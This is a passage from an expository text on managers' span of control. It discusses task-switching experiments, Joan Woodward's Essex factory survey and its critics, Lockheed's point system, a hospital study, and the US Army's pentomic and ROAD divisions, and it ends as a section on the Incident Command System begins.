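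In their second experiment, thirty-six students did arithmetic on decks of cards, either repeating one operation throughout a deck or alternating between two. Half of them saw a sign on each card showing which operation to use, and the others had to remember it.

| Operations | Cost per switch with signs | Cost per switch without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 63 ms | 508 ms |
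| Multiplication and division | 776 ms | 1,265 ms |

Rubinstein and colleagues explained the pattern by two stages, deciding which task comes next and then recalling its rules. Signs shorten the decision, while complicated rules take longer to recall. This experiment gives fairly weak evidence for the effect of signs, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance even on a one-sided test. But an earlier study by Spector and Biederman had found the same effect.

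These delays are far too short to limit anyone's span by themselves. A hundred switches at 1.4 seconds each would take less than two and a half minutes of a working day. Switching from one subordinate's problem to another's presumably takes longer, because the supervisor has to recall much more than a sorting rule, but we can't work out how much longer from card sorting.

Nor does a cost per switch lead to a fixed number of subordinates. Suppose each subordinate makes r referrals a day, and each referral takes s minutes to get into and t minutes to settle. A supervisor with H minutes available can then handle at most

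n = H / (r(s + t))

subordinates. To take some invented figures, a supervisor has four hours a day for referrals. If each subordinate makes four a day, and each takes two minutes to get into and ten to settle, the limit is five subordinates. If each makes one referral every two days, and it takes one minute to get into and five to settle, the limit is eighty. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that referrals never arrive at the same time and that the supervisor never has to look for problems that nobody has reported.

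The experiments help explain why routine work allows a wider span. Routine work leads to fewer referrals, and the supervisor can probably get into each one more quickly. A foreman with forty workers on identical machines can apply much the same rules to each problem. The health officer in Simon's example, with eleven employees, may have to turn from a treatment at the clinic to an inspector's report and then to a nurse's question.

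## Woodward's survey of factories in south Essex

In the 1950s the British sociologist Joan Woodward measured spans of control in about a hundred English factories. She found that first-line supervisors had an average of 48 subordinates in mass production and 13 in the most automated plants. Woodward attributed the difference to production technology, meaning the equipment and methods a firm uses to make its goods.

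### The region and the sample

Woodward did the research at the South East Essex Technical College, which had opened a human relations research unit in 1953. The unit was meant to use social science to improve industrial performance, and some of its money came from the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe. The Ford assembly plant at Dagenham dominated the area, which also had many varied small and medium-sized workshops (Sewell and Phillips, 2010, *Introduction*). Woodward reported the results in a forty-page government pamphlet, *Management and technology* (1958), and followed it with a full-length book, *Industrial Organization*, in 1965.

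Because Woodward chose a region rather than an industry, she could compare very different kinds of production. Mintzberg, drawing on her 1965 book, writes that her team covered about half of the region's manufacturing firms and spent between half a day and a week in each. They recorded spans of control at several levels, the extent of formal rules and the proportion of administrative staff. They also gathered general information about each firm's history and commercial success.

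Most accounts say Woodward studied about 100 firms, but Meier and Bohte write that she examined more than 200. The lower figure is almost certainly right. If 100 firms were half of those in the region, the region had about 200, and the higher figure probably counts all of them. Mintzberg breaks down one of Woodward's results by type of production, and those groups add up to only 80 firms. The other twenty or so may have used more than one type, since the team could put a firm in several categories.

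### Three types of production

Woodward distinguished eleven kinds of production and sorted them into three groups. In unit production, a firm makes single items or small batches to a customer's order, as a shipyard does. In mass production, it makes large batches of a standard product, often on an assembly line, as in a car plant. In process production, liquids, gases or chemicals flow through the plant more or less continuously, as in an oil refinery.

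| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average span of first-line supervisors | 23 | 48 | 13 |
| Span of middle managers | Widest | Intermediate | Narrowest |
| Average span of chief executives | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Layers in the production department | Fewest | Intermediate | Most |
| Non-managers per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |
| Firms run by a management committee | 3 of 24 | 10 of 31 | 20 of 25 |

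With these averages, the organization with 600 production workers in Meier and Bohte's example would have 27 first-line supervisors in unit production, 13 in mass production and 47 in process production. The median first-line span for all the firms was in the high thirties, which isn't typical of any of the three types.

No type of firm had wide spans at every level. Unit producers had the widest spans in the middle and the narrowest at the top, while process producers had narrow spans everywhere except at the top. Process firms could have both the widest spans at the top and the most layers because a chief executive with ten subordinates does little to flatten a firm whose lower managers each have few.

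Mass production also had more managers in proportion to its workforce than unit production, even though each of its first-line supervisors had about twice as many subordinates. If all the non-managers in a mass production firm had worked in groups of 48, first-line supervisors would have made up only a third of its managers. The averages are too rough to give an exact share (the same calculation for unit production leaves nobody above the first-line supervisors), but the difference between the two types of firm is large. Part of the explanation is that a firm that standardizes its work can use fewer foremen but needs people to set the standards. Mass producers had large planning departments, which needed managers too.

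### Why first-line spans rose and then fell

In unit production, the next order may differ from the last, so nobody can write detailed instructions in advance. The workers settle many problems among themselves and take the rest to their supervisor, who has to understand the work well enough to help. Woodward found that supervisors and managers in these firms were about ten years older on average than those elsewhere and relied on long practical experience rather than professional training.

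In mass production, the same tasks recur, and planners have already decided how to do them. Assembly-line workers therefore refer few problems to their supervisor, who has time to supervise far more workers.

Process production is even more standardized, but machines do the standardized work. Mintzberg gives the example of a giant oil refinery that six people operate, mostly by monitoring it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar point about the typewriter, which removed the need for office rules about clear handwriting. Most workers in Woodward's process firms were skilled and looked after the equipment, working in small groups in close contact with their supervisors.

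These workers spend much of their time on problems that the machines cannot handle. R. G. Hunt, an American writer on organizations, wrote that process firms were concerned only with exceptions, while mass producers had fewer and less serious exceptions. Mistakes can also be very expensive. Woodward mentioned a butane plant that would need about twenty years to recover its cost, and a firm with that much money in one plant has good reason to pay for closer supervision.

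The average first-line span roughly doubled from unit to mass production, then fell by almost three-quarters from mass to process production. Standardization made the wide spans in mass production possible, but automation removed many of the standardized jobs in process production.

The small number of workers may explain part of the fall. A refinery with six operators on duty can't have a first-line span of 48, however little supervision they need. Supervisors in process plants might therefore have been able to manage more people than their average of 13. They might well have been responsible for more output than any other supervisors in the survey.

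Mintzberg points out that some process industries, such as steel, still need large workforces to run their plants and are organized more like mass producers. He concludes that Woodward's findings about process firms really apply to automated production. This suggests that a steelworks should have wider first-line spans than a refinery, even though both are process plants.

Woodward called her ordering of the types a scale of technical complexity. Hunt objected that unit production can be as complex as process production, and William Starbuck, another organization theorist, thought the scale mainly measured how smoothly production flows. In 1970 Woodward and a coauthor, Reeves, instead described control as passing from administrators in unit production to a system of rules and plans in mass production and then to machines in process production. This version fits the first-line figures best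 because it separates two changes that affect spans, the introduction of rules that reduce the guidance each worker needs and of machines that reduce the number of workers.

Mass production had the smallest proportion of skilled workers and the widest first-line spans, which seems to conflict with the idea that competent subordinates allow wide spans. The type of work may explain this, because firms hire skilled workers where the work is varied or difficult, and such work produces more problems for the supervisor. Among workers doing the same job, the more competent ones may still need less attention, but Woodward's comparison between types of production cannot test that.

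In explaining mass production, Mintzberg says that routine work requires little direct supervision, but also that managers in these firms believed they had to watch and push bored workers constantly. Both can be true if the pushing came mostly from the speed of the assembly line and the standards that planners set.

### Chief executives

The chief executives' spans rose from four in unit production to seven in mass production and ten in process production. Mintzberg suggests that the heads of unit producers had less time for subordinates because they couldn't count on steady orders and had to spend more time with customers. In process firms, he thinks, specialists lower down made many of the key decisions, which left the chief executive free to supervise more people. Most process firms also had a management committee, where senior people could coordinate their decisions.

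The low figure for unit production also fits Urwick's rule about interlocking work. A unit producer's sales staff had to work closely with the product's designers, who in turn worked closely with the people who made it. In process firms, Woodward found research staff who knew very little about what managers in other departments did. The department heads of a process firm probably needed less help coordinating their work, so the chief executive could supervise more of them. The rule doesn't explain the difference between mass and process production as well, because mass producers also kept their departments apart.

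Woodward noticed that mass producers followed the traditional advice on management most closely. They had clearly defined duties, a strict separation between managers and advisers, and chief executives who often had five to seven subordinates. Unit and process producers departed from this advice in different ways. Advocates of the usual recommendation of about six subordinates may therefore have mistaken a reasonable description of the top of mass-production firms for a general rule. The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management's *Woodward, Joan (1916–1971)* (2016) calls the idea that structure depends on production technology her main contribution. The idea became a foundation of contingency theory, which holds that the best way to organize depends on the circumstances.

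### Did successful firms have typical spans?

Woodward also compared structure with commercial success. Meier and Bohte report that she found similar spans among the successful firms within each type, and they hypothesize from this that an organization does best when its spans are close to the average for its type. If they are right, a first-line span of 48 would be normal in a car plant but would be a concern in a refinery.

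The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that spans differ between types, partly because the groups are small. If a quarter of the 24 unit producers counted as successful, the finding for that type would rest on six firms. Even if spans had no effect on success, at least five of those six would fall within the middle half of the 24 about one time in thirteen. The team recorded several features of each firm's structure, so some could easily have shown such a pattern by chance. The same pattern in all three types would be harder to dismiss, provided the unsuccessful firms were clearly further from the median.

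The measure of success was also rough. A researcher can tell a thriving company from a failing one using general information from a short visit, but that information is a poor basis for finer comparisons between firms in different industries. A chemical company may have done well in the 1950s because demand for its product was growing, regardless of how many people each supervisor managed. Woodward did not control for such differences.

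Even a reliable correlation would not show that unusual spans cause a firm's troubles, because the troubles could cause the unusual spans. A firm that loses orders may lay off workers before foremen, which narrows its spans. A firm that grows too quickly may hire workers before it can find supervisors, which widens them.

Keller, Slocum and Susman later found that process firms with flexible, informal structures were more successful than those with bureaucratic ones. This supports Woodward's broader view that a firm's structure should suit its technology, but it is only weak evidence on whether the average span is the best one. Meier and Bohte later tested the idea that the average span is best on Texas school districts, which all do the same kind of work.

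### The Aston group's challenge

The strongest challenge to Woodward came from researchers at what is now Aston University in Birmingham. They studied 46 local organizations, including service providers as well as manufacturers, and rated how automated, rigid and interconnected each one's workflow was. A car factory, a food manufacturer and a swimming baths department scored high. Retail stores, an education department and a building firm scored low.

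Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey (1969), in *Operations technology and organization structure*, found little support for the claim that technology shapes an organization as a whole. Size mattered more. Larger organizations generally had more specialized jobs and more formal procedures. Technology mostly affected features close to the workflow itself, such as the proportion of employees in maintenance and the span of first-line supervisors. Hickson and his colleagues argued that Woodward had found wider effects because most of her firms were small, and in a small firm even the chief executive is close to the shop floor.

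This criticism does not affect Woodward's main finding about spans, because first-line supervisors are the managers closest to the workflow. The dispute is about the chief executives' spans and the number of layers.

Woodward had a partial answer to those points. In her sample, the type of production was unrelated to the size of the firm. Some unit producers had many employees and some process producers had few, so size could not easily account for the differences between the types. The management researcher Pradip Khandwalla later confirmed that size and technology were not significantly correlated, but also that size strongly influenced other parts of the structure, such as how far top managers delegate decisions. However, a sample of mostly small firms can't show whether technology still affects the top levels of a very large firm, where many layers separate the chief executive from production.

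Later studies gave some support to both sides. Peter Blau and colleagues reached the Aston group's conclusion when they treated Woodward's types as points on a single straight scale. When they treated unit, mass and process production as three separate groups, her general pattern held up well regardless of size. This choice matters because the average first-line spans, 23, 48 and 13, peak at mass production. A straight line fitted to them falls gently from 33 to 23, so an analyst who looked only at the line would conclude that technology made a modest difference and would miss the peak.

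A review by John Child and Roger Mansfield, which Mintzberg cites, found that size was the better predictor of formal rules and of how centralized decisions were, while technology was the better predictor of spans and the number of layers. The findings on spans supported Woodward's view, even above first-line supervisors.

In *Technology and Span of Control*, Collins and Hull (1986) called the rise and fall of first-line spans widely replicated and tried to explain it using data from 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey. They started from the idea that the pattern was a by-product of how much tasks varied in each type of production, and after reviewing earlier research they also considered size, complexity and automation. If their starting idea is right, Woodward's types matter for first-line spans largely because of the diversity of the work, a factor Gulick had already named in 1937. Tasks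 vary with each order in unit production and with each fault in an automated plant, but much less on an assembly line.

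## Lockheed's point system for setting managers' spans

Woodward's averages describe whole types of factory, but a company usually has to set the span of one particular manager. Around 1960 the Lockheed Missiles and Space Company, a division of the American aircraft maker Lockheed, developed a procedure for this. Its analysts scored a manager's job on several determinants, added up the points and looked up a suggested span in a table, where more points meant a narrower span.

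Writers on management had already listed many conditions that affect span. These lists don't help much when the conditions conflict, as when a manager's subordinates do similar work in different cities. Rogers, who describes the scheme, writes that no formula can weigh all the determinants in every situation, and Lockheed considered its procedure only a guide.

### The factors and their points

The analysts settled on seven factors. Similarity of functions is how alike the subordinates' jobs are, and geographic contiguity is how close together they work. These correspond to Gulick's diversity and dispersion. Complexity of functions concerns the nature of the subordinates' duties. Direction and control is how much of the manager's attention the subordinates need. Coordination is the time and effort it takes to fit their actions together and keep the unit in step with the rest of the company.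 Planning covers how important, difficult and time-consuming it is to set future programs and goals. Organizational assistance is the help a manager gets from assistants and staff departments. First-line supervisors could also count help from lead men, the senior workers in a group.

The first six factors carry points, with five degrees for each.

| Factor | Lightest load | Light | Medium | Heavy | Heaviest load |
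|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of functions | Identical: 1 | Essentially alike: 2 | Similar: 3 | Inherently different: 4 | Fundamentally distinct: 5 |
| Geographic contiguity | All together: 1 | One building: 2 | Separate buildings, one site: 3 | Separate sites, one area: 4 | Dispersed areas: 5 |
| Complexity of functions | Simple, repetitive: 2 | Routine: 4 | Some complexity: 6 | Complex, varied: 8 | Highly complex, varied: 10 |
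| Direction and control | Minimum supervision: 3 | Limited: 6 | Moderate, periodic: 9 | Frequent, continuing: 12 | Constant, close: 15 |
| Coordination | Minimum relations with others: 2 | Limited to defined courses: 4 | Moderate, easily controlled: 6 | Considerable, close: 8 | Extensive, nonrecurring: 10 |
| Planning | Minimum scope: 2 | Limited scope: 4 | Moderate scope: 6 | Considerable effort, only broad policies as a guide: 8 | Extensive effort in uncharted areas: 10 |

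Direction and control has the most weight, with 15 of the 55 possible points. This makes sense, because most of the other factors describe conditions that may create supervisory work for a manager, while direction and control measures that work more directly. The management writer Peter Drucker similarly thought that the number of people a manager can be responsible for depends on how much help and teaching they need to reach the objectives of their own jobs.

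The seventh factor, help from assistants, reduces the total. Lockheed gave each kind of assistant a percentage and multiplied the manager's points by it, so that having an assistant allowed a wider span. The analysts converted the result into a suggested span for middle managers and roughly doubled that span for first-line supervisors, as in the last column.

| Points | Suggested span, middle managers | Doubled, for first-line supervisors |
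|---|---|---|
| 40–42 | 4–5 | 8–10 |
| 37–39 | 4–6 | 8–12 |
| 34–36 | 4–7 | 8–14 |
| 31–33 | 5–8 | 10–16 |
| 28–30 | 6–9 | 12–18 |
| 25–27 | 7–10 | 14–20 |
| 22–24 | 8–11 | 16–22 |

The doubling is a little odd. Rogers points out that first-line supervisors deal with people who do specialized and carefully prescribed work, but the points for complexity and direction should already reflect that. Perhaps middle managers also have to deal with the people and problems in each subordinate's section.

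### Two jobs scored from start to finish

Two hypothetical middle managers work at a missile company. The first runs an assembly department, and their subordinates supervise sections that assemble similar components in one building. The second manages the development of a guidance system, and their subordinates lead teams of different specialists in several buildings on the same site.

| Factor | Assembly manager | Guidance manager |
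|---|---|---|
| Similarity of functions | Essentially alike: 2 | Inherently different: 4 |
| Geographic contiguity | One building: 2 | Separate buildings, one site: 3 |
| Complexity of functions | Routine: 4 | Highly complex: 10 |
| Direction and control | Limited: 6 | Moderate, periodic: 9 |
| Coordination | Moderate: 6 | Considerable, close: 8 |
| Planning | Limited scope: 4 | Considerable effort: 8 |
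| Total | 24 | 42 |
| Suggested span | 8–11 | 4–5 |

If the guidance manager gets an assistant, and we assume for illustration that this kind of assistant reduces the total by a quarter, the 42 points become 31.5 and the suggested span rises to 5–8. The wider span may not save a salary, because the company pays two people to supervise eight team leaders whether they report to two managers with four each or to one manager with an assistant.

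Staff departments are less certain to help. Gerald Fisch thought that support groups can do some of a middle manager's work, which agrees with Lockheed's treatment. Mintzberg expects the opposite where managers and staff specialists depend heavily on one another, because dealing with the specialists takes time the manager could have spent on subordinates. Under Lockheed's scheme, such a manager would gain points for coordination and lose some for assistance, so the total could rise or fall.

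### What a point is worth

Each band in the conversion table covers three points, and the top of the suggested range falls by one subordinate with each higher band.

The weights can therefore be converted into numbers of subordinates. If subordinates who needed minimum supervision began to need constant supervision, the manager's score would rise by 12 points, which would reduce the span by four people. A change from one extreme to the other in complexity, coordination or planning adds eight points and reduces the span by two or three. Moving everyone from a single room to widely scattered regions adds only four points and reduces it by one or two. Lockheed evidently thought distance mattered, but much less than Gulick's comparison of one building with several cities might suggest.

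Small differences in judgment can also add up. If an analyst chose the next heavier degree on all six factors, the assembly manager's score would rise from 24 to 35, and the suggested span would drop from 8–11 to 4–7. Lockheed's specific criteria for awarding points should have reduced such disagreements, but the company still emphasized that choosing and scoring the factors took judgment.

The spans in the table also cover a fairly narrow range. A job can score from 11 to 55 points, but the table runs only from 22 to 42, presumably because most of Lockheed's middle managers scored in that range. If the pattern continued downward, even the minimum score of 11 would give a span of only 12–15, or 24–30 for a first-line supervisor. Woodward's first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 48. A missile company is probably more like her unit producers, whose average of 23 is close to the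 widest spans in Lockheed's table. Another company therefore could not simply borrow the table, even if it agreed with Lockheed about which factors matter.

### The trouble with adding

A more basic problem is that the scheme adds up the factors, even though the effect of each on a manager's time depends on the others. If a company halves both the number of referrals from each subordinate and the time each referral takes, the manager can handle four times as many subordinates. Lockheed's scheme would add only a few subordinates for the first improvement and a few more for the second.

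Mintzberg expects complex work to require small groups mainly when the tasks depend on one another. In his own university faculty, he and fifty colleagues worked under one dean, with no department heads in between, and he says it ran smoothly. Professors are highly trained and mostly teach their own classes, so they need little from the dean.

Lockheed's points would suggest a much narrower span for this dean than the actual 51. If the faculty scored 10 points for complexity, 3 for direction and control, 3 for similarity, 2 for contiguity and 4 each for coordination and planning, the total would be 26. That suggests 7–10 subordinates, or 14–20 after doubling because the professors supervise nobody. Even with the minimum score on everything except complexity, the total would be 19, and the doubled span would reach only 24 if the table's pattern continued.

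Suppose the same people worked together on a research project that scored the maximum 10 points for coordination. The six extra points would reduce the dean's suggested span by two, or by four after doubling. Mintzberg's account implies a much larger drop, from a group of fifty to one small enough for its members to talk with each other constantly.

Adding the scores can also count the same thing twice. Complex duties often require more of a manager's attention, so they can raise the score for direction and control as well as the score for complexity. Work that becomes one degree more complex may then add five points instead of two. That isn't necessarily a mistake if the analysts chose the weights with the overlap in mind, but then the points don't measure how much complexity matters by itself.

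Because the scheme is simple, a manager can see where the points come from and dispute a particular one, which is harder to do with a general opinion that a department has too many bosses. Adding up points may also be accurate enough for fairly similar jobs in one company. The scheme is least reliable for unusual jobs like the dean's, where one condition changes the importance of another.

### Factors that Lockheed left out

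None of the seven factors concerns the manager's abilities, although Rogers lists knowledge, energy and personality among the things that affect span. A manager with more energy and a better knowledge of the work can presumably supervise more people than another whose job has the same score. The management scholars Harold Koontz and Cyril O'Donnell accepted that personality may matter for an executive's success, but thought that treating it as a basic determinant confuses the qualities of a person with factors that apply more generally. If spans depended on who held each job, a company might have to rearrange a department every time a manager left.

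Lockheed's scheme also has no separate factor for Gulick's stability over time. Changes in technology or policy create a need for training, which is one reason Rogers expects less training in old industries such as banking and railroads. In the scheme, rapid change would count only indirectly, through higher scores for planning or for direction and control. This gap is surprising for a missile manufacturer around 1960, but it may have mattered little inside the company, because change that affects every department equally cannot explain why one manager should have a wider span than another.

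Consultants still use similar lists. Deloitte's *Ideal op models balance oversight and efficiency* measures what it calls supervisory burden by the similarity, standardization, complexity and interdependency of the work. Lockheed's scheme had factors close to all of these except standardization, which it covered only in part, by giving few points to routine work. Deloitte's list does not include distance.

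### What happened when Lockheed used it

Lockheed chose the weights by judging which factors were most critical and then testing the points against actual cases. This is a reasonable way to make a scheme consistent with experience. But if the cases were managers with their existing spans, a good fit would show only that the points reproduced what the company already did, not that those managers had the right number of subordinates.

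Lockheed made only limited use of the procedure. According to Rogers, spans widened in every case, and the company needed fewer people as a result. He doesn't say how much spans widened or how many layers of management disappeared.

The changes all widened managers' spans, which is suspicious. If the points had matched the company's average practice, some managers should have had too many subordinates by this measure. Perhaps Lockheed applied the scheme only to departments that already seemed to have too many managers, or perhaps the analysts deliberately set the suggested spans wider than usual. Both would be sensible ways to cut costs, but they wouldn't test whether the suggested spans are the best ones.

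The savings are not much of a test either, because wider spans always require fewer managers, however well those managers do the job. To find out whether the wider spans worked, Lockheed would have had to compare something like delays, errors or unanswered referrals before and after the change, and Rogers reports no such comparison.

### Bell's study of a hospital

Academic researchers were also testing ideas about what determines span. Udell (1967) studied American managers in *An Empirical Test of Hypotheses Relating to Span of Control*, and Gerald Bell published a study of a community hospital the same year. Bell interviewed supervisors and their employees about three possible determinants: the complexity of the subordinates' jobs, the complexity of the supervisor's own job and the closeness of supervision.

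Supervisors had narrower spans when their subordinates' jobs were highly complex, as Lockheed's point system would predict. Their spans were also narrower when their own jobs were more complex, which Lockheed had no separate factor for, although its planning and coordination factors cover part of it. The two kinds of complexity tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Bell concluded that the technology of the work was a key determinant of span, which is close to Woodward's view, but a single hospital is limited evidence for that conclusion.

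The closeness of supervision was unrelated to span. This does not necessarily contradict Lockheed's scheme, which gives direction and control the most weight, because Lockheed scored how much attention subordinates need rather than how closely they are actually supervised. A head nurse with too many inexperienced nurses may supervise them loosely for lack of time, but their need for attention would still be a good reason to give the head nurse fewer of them.

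Another explanation, from Mintzberg, is that people with complex, interlocking jobs need a small group rather than close supervision. That would account for Bell's finding that spans were narrow where jobs were complex but had no clear link to the closeness of supervision. If Mintzberg is right, a low score for direction and control would not be enough to justify a wide span, because the group might still have to stay small so that its members could talk with one another.

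## Army divisions and the Incident Command System

Lockheed's analysts had time to study an individual manager's job, but armies and fire services have to set spans before they know what the next battle or fire will require. A commander with too many subordinates may not find out until people are already in danger. Rogers, an infantry officer, thought battlefield conditions call for tight control and therefore a very narrow span. The US Army nevertheless widened the spans in its infantry divisions in the late 1950s, then narrowed them again a few years later. American fire services have kept spans narrow since the 1970s, but they add and remove layers of command as an emergency grows and shrinks.

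### Five battle groups under one general

In the Second World War and Korea, an American infantry division had three regiments, each regiment had three battalions, and each battalion had three rifle companies. In 1956, General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, announced the pentomic division, which abolished the regiment and the battalion as fighting units. Its five battle groups reported directly to the division commander, and each was led by a colonel who commanded four rifle companies, later five.

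The change removed a layer of command. The old division had 27 rifle companies, with twelve commanders (three regimental and nine battalion) between them and the general. Once each battle group gained a fifth company, the new division had 25 rifle companies, with five commanders in between.

The main reason was nuclear weapons. Army leaders expected both sides to use small ones on the battlefield, where troops massed along a front would be an obvious target. Units would have to stay scattered, come together to attack and then scatter again. According to *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century*, a RAND history, the planners wanted a battle group large enough to fight independently but small enough that the Army could withstand its loss. They initially settled on 1,427 soldiers.

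They also had some reason to think that one general could manage five such groups. In field tests in 1954, better radios seemed to allow a division commander to control five units instead of three. The generals' own war experience also suggested that five was manageable. *The Early Modern Brigade, 1958-1972*, a chapter of John McGrath's history of the brigade, explains that two airborne divisions, the 82nd and the 101st, spent most of the campaign in northern Europe with two extra parachute regiments each, so their commanders had five regiments to control. But the precedent was much weaker support for widening the colonels' span, because those regiments had battalions and their colonels did not have to direct every company themselves.

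The Army also had a budgetary reason to adopt the pentomic division. President Eisenhower's defense policy relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, mostly by the Air Force. Byler reports in *The Pentomic Transition* (2020) that by 1957 the Army received only 22% of the defense budget, less than half of the Air Force's share. A smaller division with a nuclear mission helped the Army justify itself. Taylor admitted that "pentomic", which referred to the division's five groups and the atomic battlefield, was a "Madison Avenue adjective".

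The pentomic division widened the span of control and dispersed the units at the same time, even though Gulick had argued that dispersion narrows the span one person can manage. According to *The Airborne Mafia* (2025), a history of the paratroop generals who led the Army in this period, one of them, James Gavin, thought a division might have to hold twice the ten to fifteen miles of front that it held in the Second World War. A battalion would then need as much communications equipment as he had used to command a whole division. The Army reorganized without that equipment and changed direction before it arrived.

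The division commander's real span was much wider than five because supporting units also reported to him. Commanders were swamped by messages from sixteen units. The commander of the older division had likewise had a span well above three, since that division had its own artillery, engineers and signal troops. A colonel commanding a battle group had to coordinate five rifle companies, a mortar battery, a tank company, supporting artillery and a reconnaissance platoon, nine units in all. Army Times' *Should the Army Bring Back the Pentomic Division* (2025) quotes the memoir of Colonel David Hackworth, who also counted at least nine and considered that "well beyond the effective span of control for most colonels of the day".

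### Was the span to blame?

The best-known exercises from these years tested an earlier design, which had seven infantry battalions and no regiments. Two divisions tried it in February 1955, in Exercises Follow Me and Blue Bolt, and had problems with command and control. *The Airborne Mafia* reports that the proposed solution was a larger staff and one more infantry battalion. The extra battalion would have widened the commander's span, so whoever proposed it apparently thought he needed more help rather than fewer subordinates. Late that year, more than 100,000 soldiers took part in Exercise Sage Brush in Louisiana, where observers saw no marked improvement over the old three-regiment division.

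These exercises were not very realistic either. In Follow Me and Blue Bolt, commanders could use only the nuclear strikes scripted in advance, so the Army learned little about how such strikes would affect troop movements. The pentomic design had a shorter trial with the 101st Airborne Division in 1956. The command responsible for Army forces in the United States evaluated the design favorably, but units in Germany found it inadequate. No exercise seems to have varied only the number of battle groups, so nobody can say whether five was too many.

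The division had many other faults, all of which it would have had with three battle groups. It had too little artillery, which was Gavin's main complaint when he called it "really a mess". It had enough armored carriers to move only one battle group at a time. The Army never finished an official manual on how the new formations should fight or worked out how to supply units scattered over a nuclear battlefield.

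Much of the Army's saving in manpower came from cutting staffs and support troops, and its radios were not good enough for the distances involved. Each subordinate therefore took more of a commander's time, and the commander had fewer people to help, just as the number of subordinates went up. The wide span probably made the division harder to control, but the Army had also removed most of what might have made that span workable.

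The missing layer also left majors and lieutenant colonels with no unit to command, because captains reported directly to colonels. They therefore had no way to prepare for commanding a larger unit. This would have been a problem even if every colonel had coped easily with nine subordinates.

The original design included a way to put a layer back. The assistant division commander had a small brigade headquarters, which could take charge of any units the division commander assigned to it. Divisions hardly used this headquarters, according to *The Early Modern Brigade, 1958-1972*, and the Army dropped it in February 1960.

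The next design, the Reorganization Objective Army Division (ROAD), made such headquarters standard. President Kennedy approved it in 1961, two divisions tried it in 1962, and the others had changed over by 1964. Each division had three brigade headquarters with no permanent troops, and the division commander gave each brigade two to five battalions for a particular mission. This structure closely resembled the British division that Graicunas had used as an example.

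A ROAD infantry division had ten battalions, eight of infantry and two of tanks. In combat they came under the division's three brigades, but for administration each dealt directly with division headquarters. Spans were therefore narrow in combat and wide for administration. This seems sensible because in battle the battalions' work is interdependent and the situation can change within minutes, while administrative requests are more routine and a staff can handle most of them.

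ROAD changed more than the number of subordinate units, so the return to three does not prove that five had failed. It gave infantry units their own armored carriers and doubled the division's aircraft. It also brought the Army closer to the German brigade structure, which NATO had adopted as its standard. And Kennedy wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons, so the original reason for five scattered groups had become much less important.

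### What fifty-five officers told the Army Research Institute

By the 1990s the Army was again considering removing layers, this time because it had fewer soldiers and a greater variety of missions. The Army Research Institute, which studies training and performance, wanted to know how many units a commander could control effectively. For *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (1998), Ford, Mullen and Christ interviewed 55 officers about missions they had taken part in.

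Ford and colleagues began by rejecting the "rule of five" that management consultants recommended. They traced the rule to 1950s research on the span of attention, including Miller's, and on small groups, in which groups of five were the most cohesive. Later psychologists had found that people can get around such limits when tasks are similar and standardized. Ford and colleagues therefore treated a commander's capacity to process information as the scarce resource, and the number of subordinate units as only one of the demands on it.

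Their seven factors came from an earlier model by Wenzel and Christ. Forty-four of the officers, ranging from company commanders to a corps commander, discussed combat missions and rated how each factor had affected command and control, from −3 ("much harder") to +3 ("much easier").

| Factor | What it includes | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unit continuity | Shared experience, familiar procedures | 1.88 |
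| Individual characteristics | Skill of the commander, staff and subordinate leaders | 1.68 |
| Technology | Radios and command systems | 1.27 |
| Organizational structure | Number and type of units, structure of the staff | 0.83 |
| Task characteristics | Specialized knowledge, need for units to coordinate | −0.27 |
| External organizations | Allies, civilian agencies, charities | −0.51 |
| Complexity of environment | Enemy, terrain, time, ambiguity | −1.68 |

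The number of subordinates is only part of the fourth factor, which officers on average considered a slight help. Having worked together before helped most. Officers in battalions had the hardest time. They rated the environment at −2.67 and their organizational structure at 0.11, or almost no help. Ford and colleagues thought this probably reflected inexperienced subordinates and too little time to prepare.

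Five brigade commanders had between six and eleven subordinate units, and only one, who had nine, called the number a hindrance. Six artillery commanders with five to eight units reported no problem. Of the three officers who commanded battalion task forces of eight or nine units, one mentioned a slight hindrance.

Like the pentomic battle groups, the task forces were made up mostly of company-sized units under captains. If two of the three task force commanders could manage eight or nine of these in the 1990s, the pentomic colonels' trouble may have come as much from their radios and small staffs as from the number of units. But three officers are far too few to settle the point, and a task force, unlike a battle group, does not have to fight alone on a nuclear battlefield.

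Only commanders of supply, maintenance and medical units consistently thought their spans were too wide. The corps support command had twelve battalions, with the equivalent of 59 companies among them. Each battalion supporting a brigade had twelve subordinate units, and two of the three commanders said this hindered them. The three commanders of division support commands had no trouble with seven subordinates, but they had difficulty with the number of other units they had to supply. Those units don't count toward span of control, but they also take up the commander's time. Ford and colleagues judged that unfamiliarity with the supported units did at least as much harm as the number of subordinates.

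The data do not establish a maximum span. Each officer described one mission with one span, so the study cannot show how the same mission would have gone with two more or two fewer units. The officers also rated their missions' success and difficulty, but the study did not compare these ratings with the number of subordinates. Of the 44 combat missions, 41 were training exercises. More than half were large command exercises in which, as four division officers remarked, commanders could easily meet their subordinates face to face. That would be much harder in a war, so the exercises may have made wide spans look easier than they are.

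The remaining eleven officers had taken part in operations such as peacekeeping in Somalia and relief work after Hurricane Andrew, and none of them complained about the number of subordinate units. Ford and colleagues called the sample too small for definitive conclusions, but within it, officers outside the support units seldom named the number of subordinates as their main difficulty.

Layman's *Does the U.S. Army Need Divisions?* starts from a 2001 interview in which the Secretary of the Army, Thomas White, spoke of copying civilian industry and eventually eliminating the division as a level. The Army still has divisions, and its planning doctrine still favors narrow spans, holding that a commander can effectively command two to six subordinate units, depending on the situation. Six was also the top of Hamilton's range in 1921. More units give the commander more possible combinations but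 also require more decisions, which slows everyone's reactions.

### Adding and removing layers at a fire

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed sixteen people and destroyed about 700 buildings in thirteen days. Fire departments came from all over the state to help, but they used different terms, radio frequencies and chains of command. With money from Congress, federal, state and local fire services in southern California spent much of the decade designing a common system, the Incident Command System. Other emergency services later adopted it for floods, earthquakes and chemical spills. Since the early 2000s, the federal government has required recipients of emergency preparedness grants to use it.

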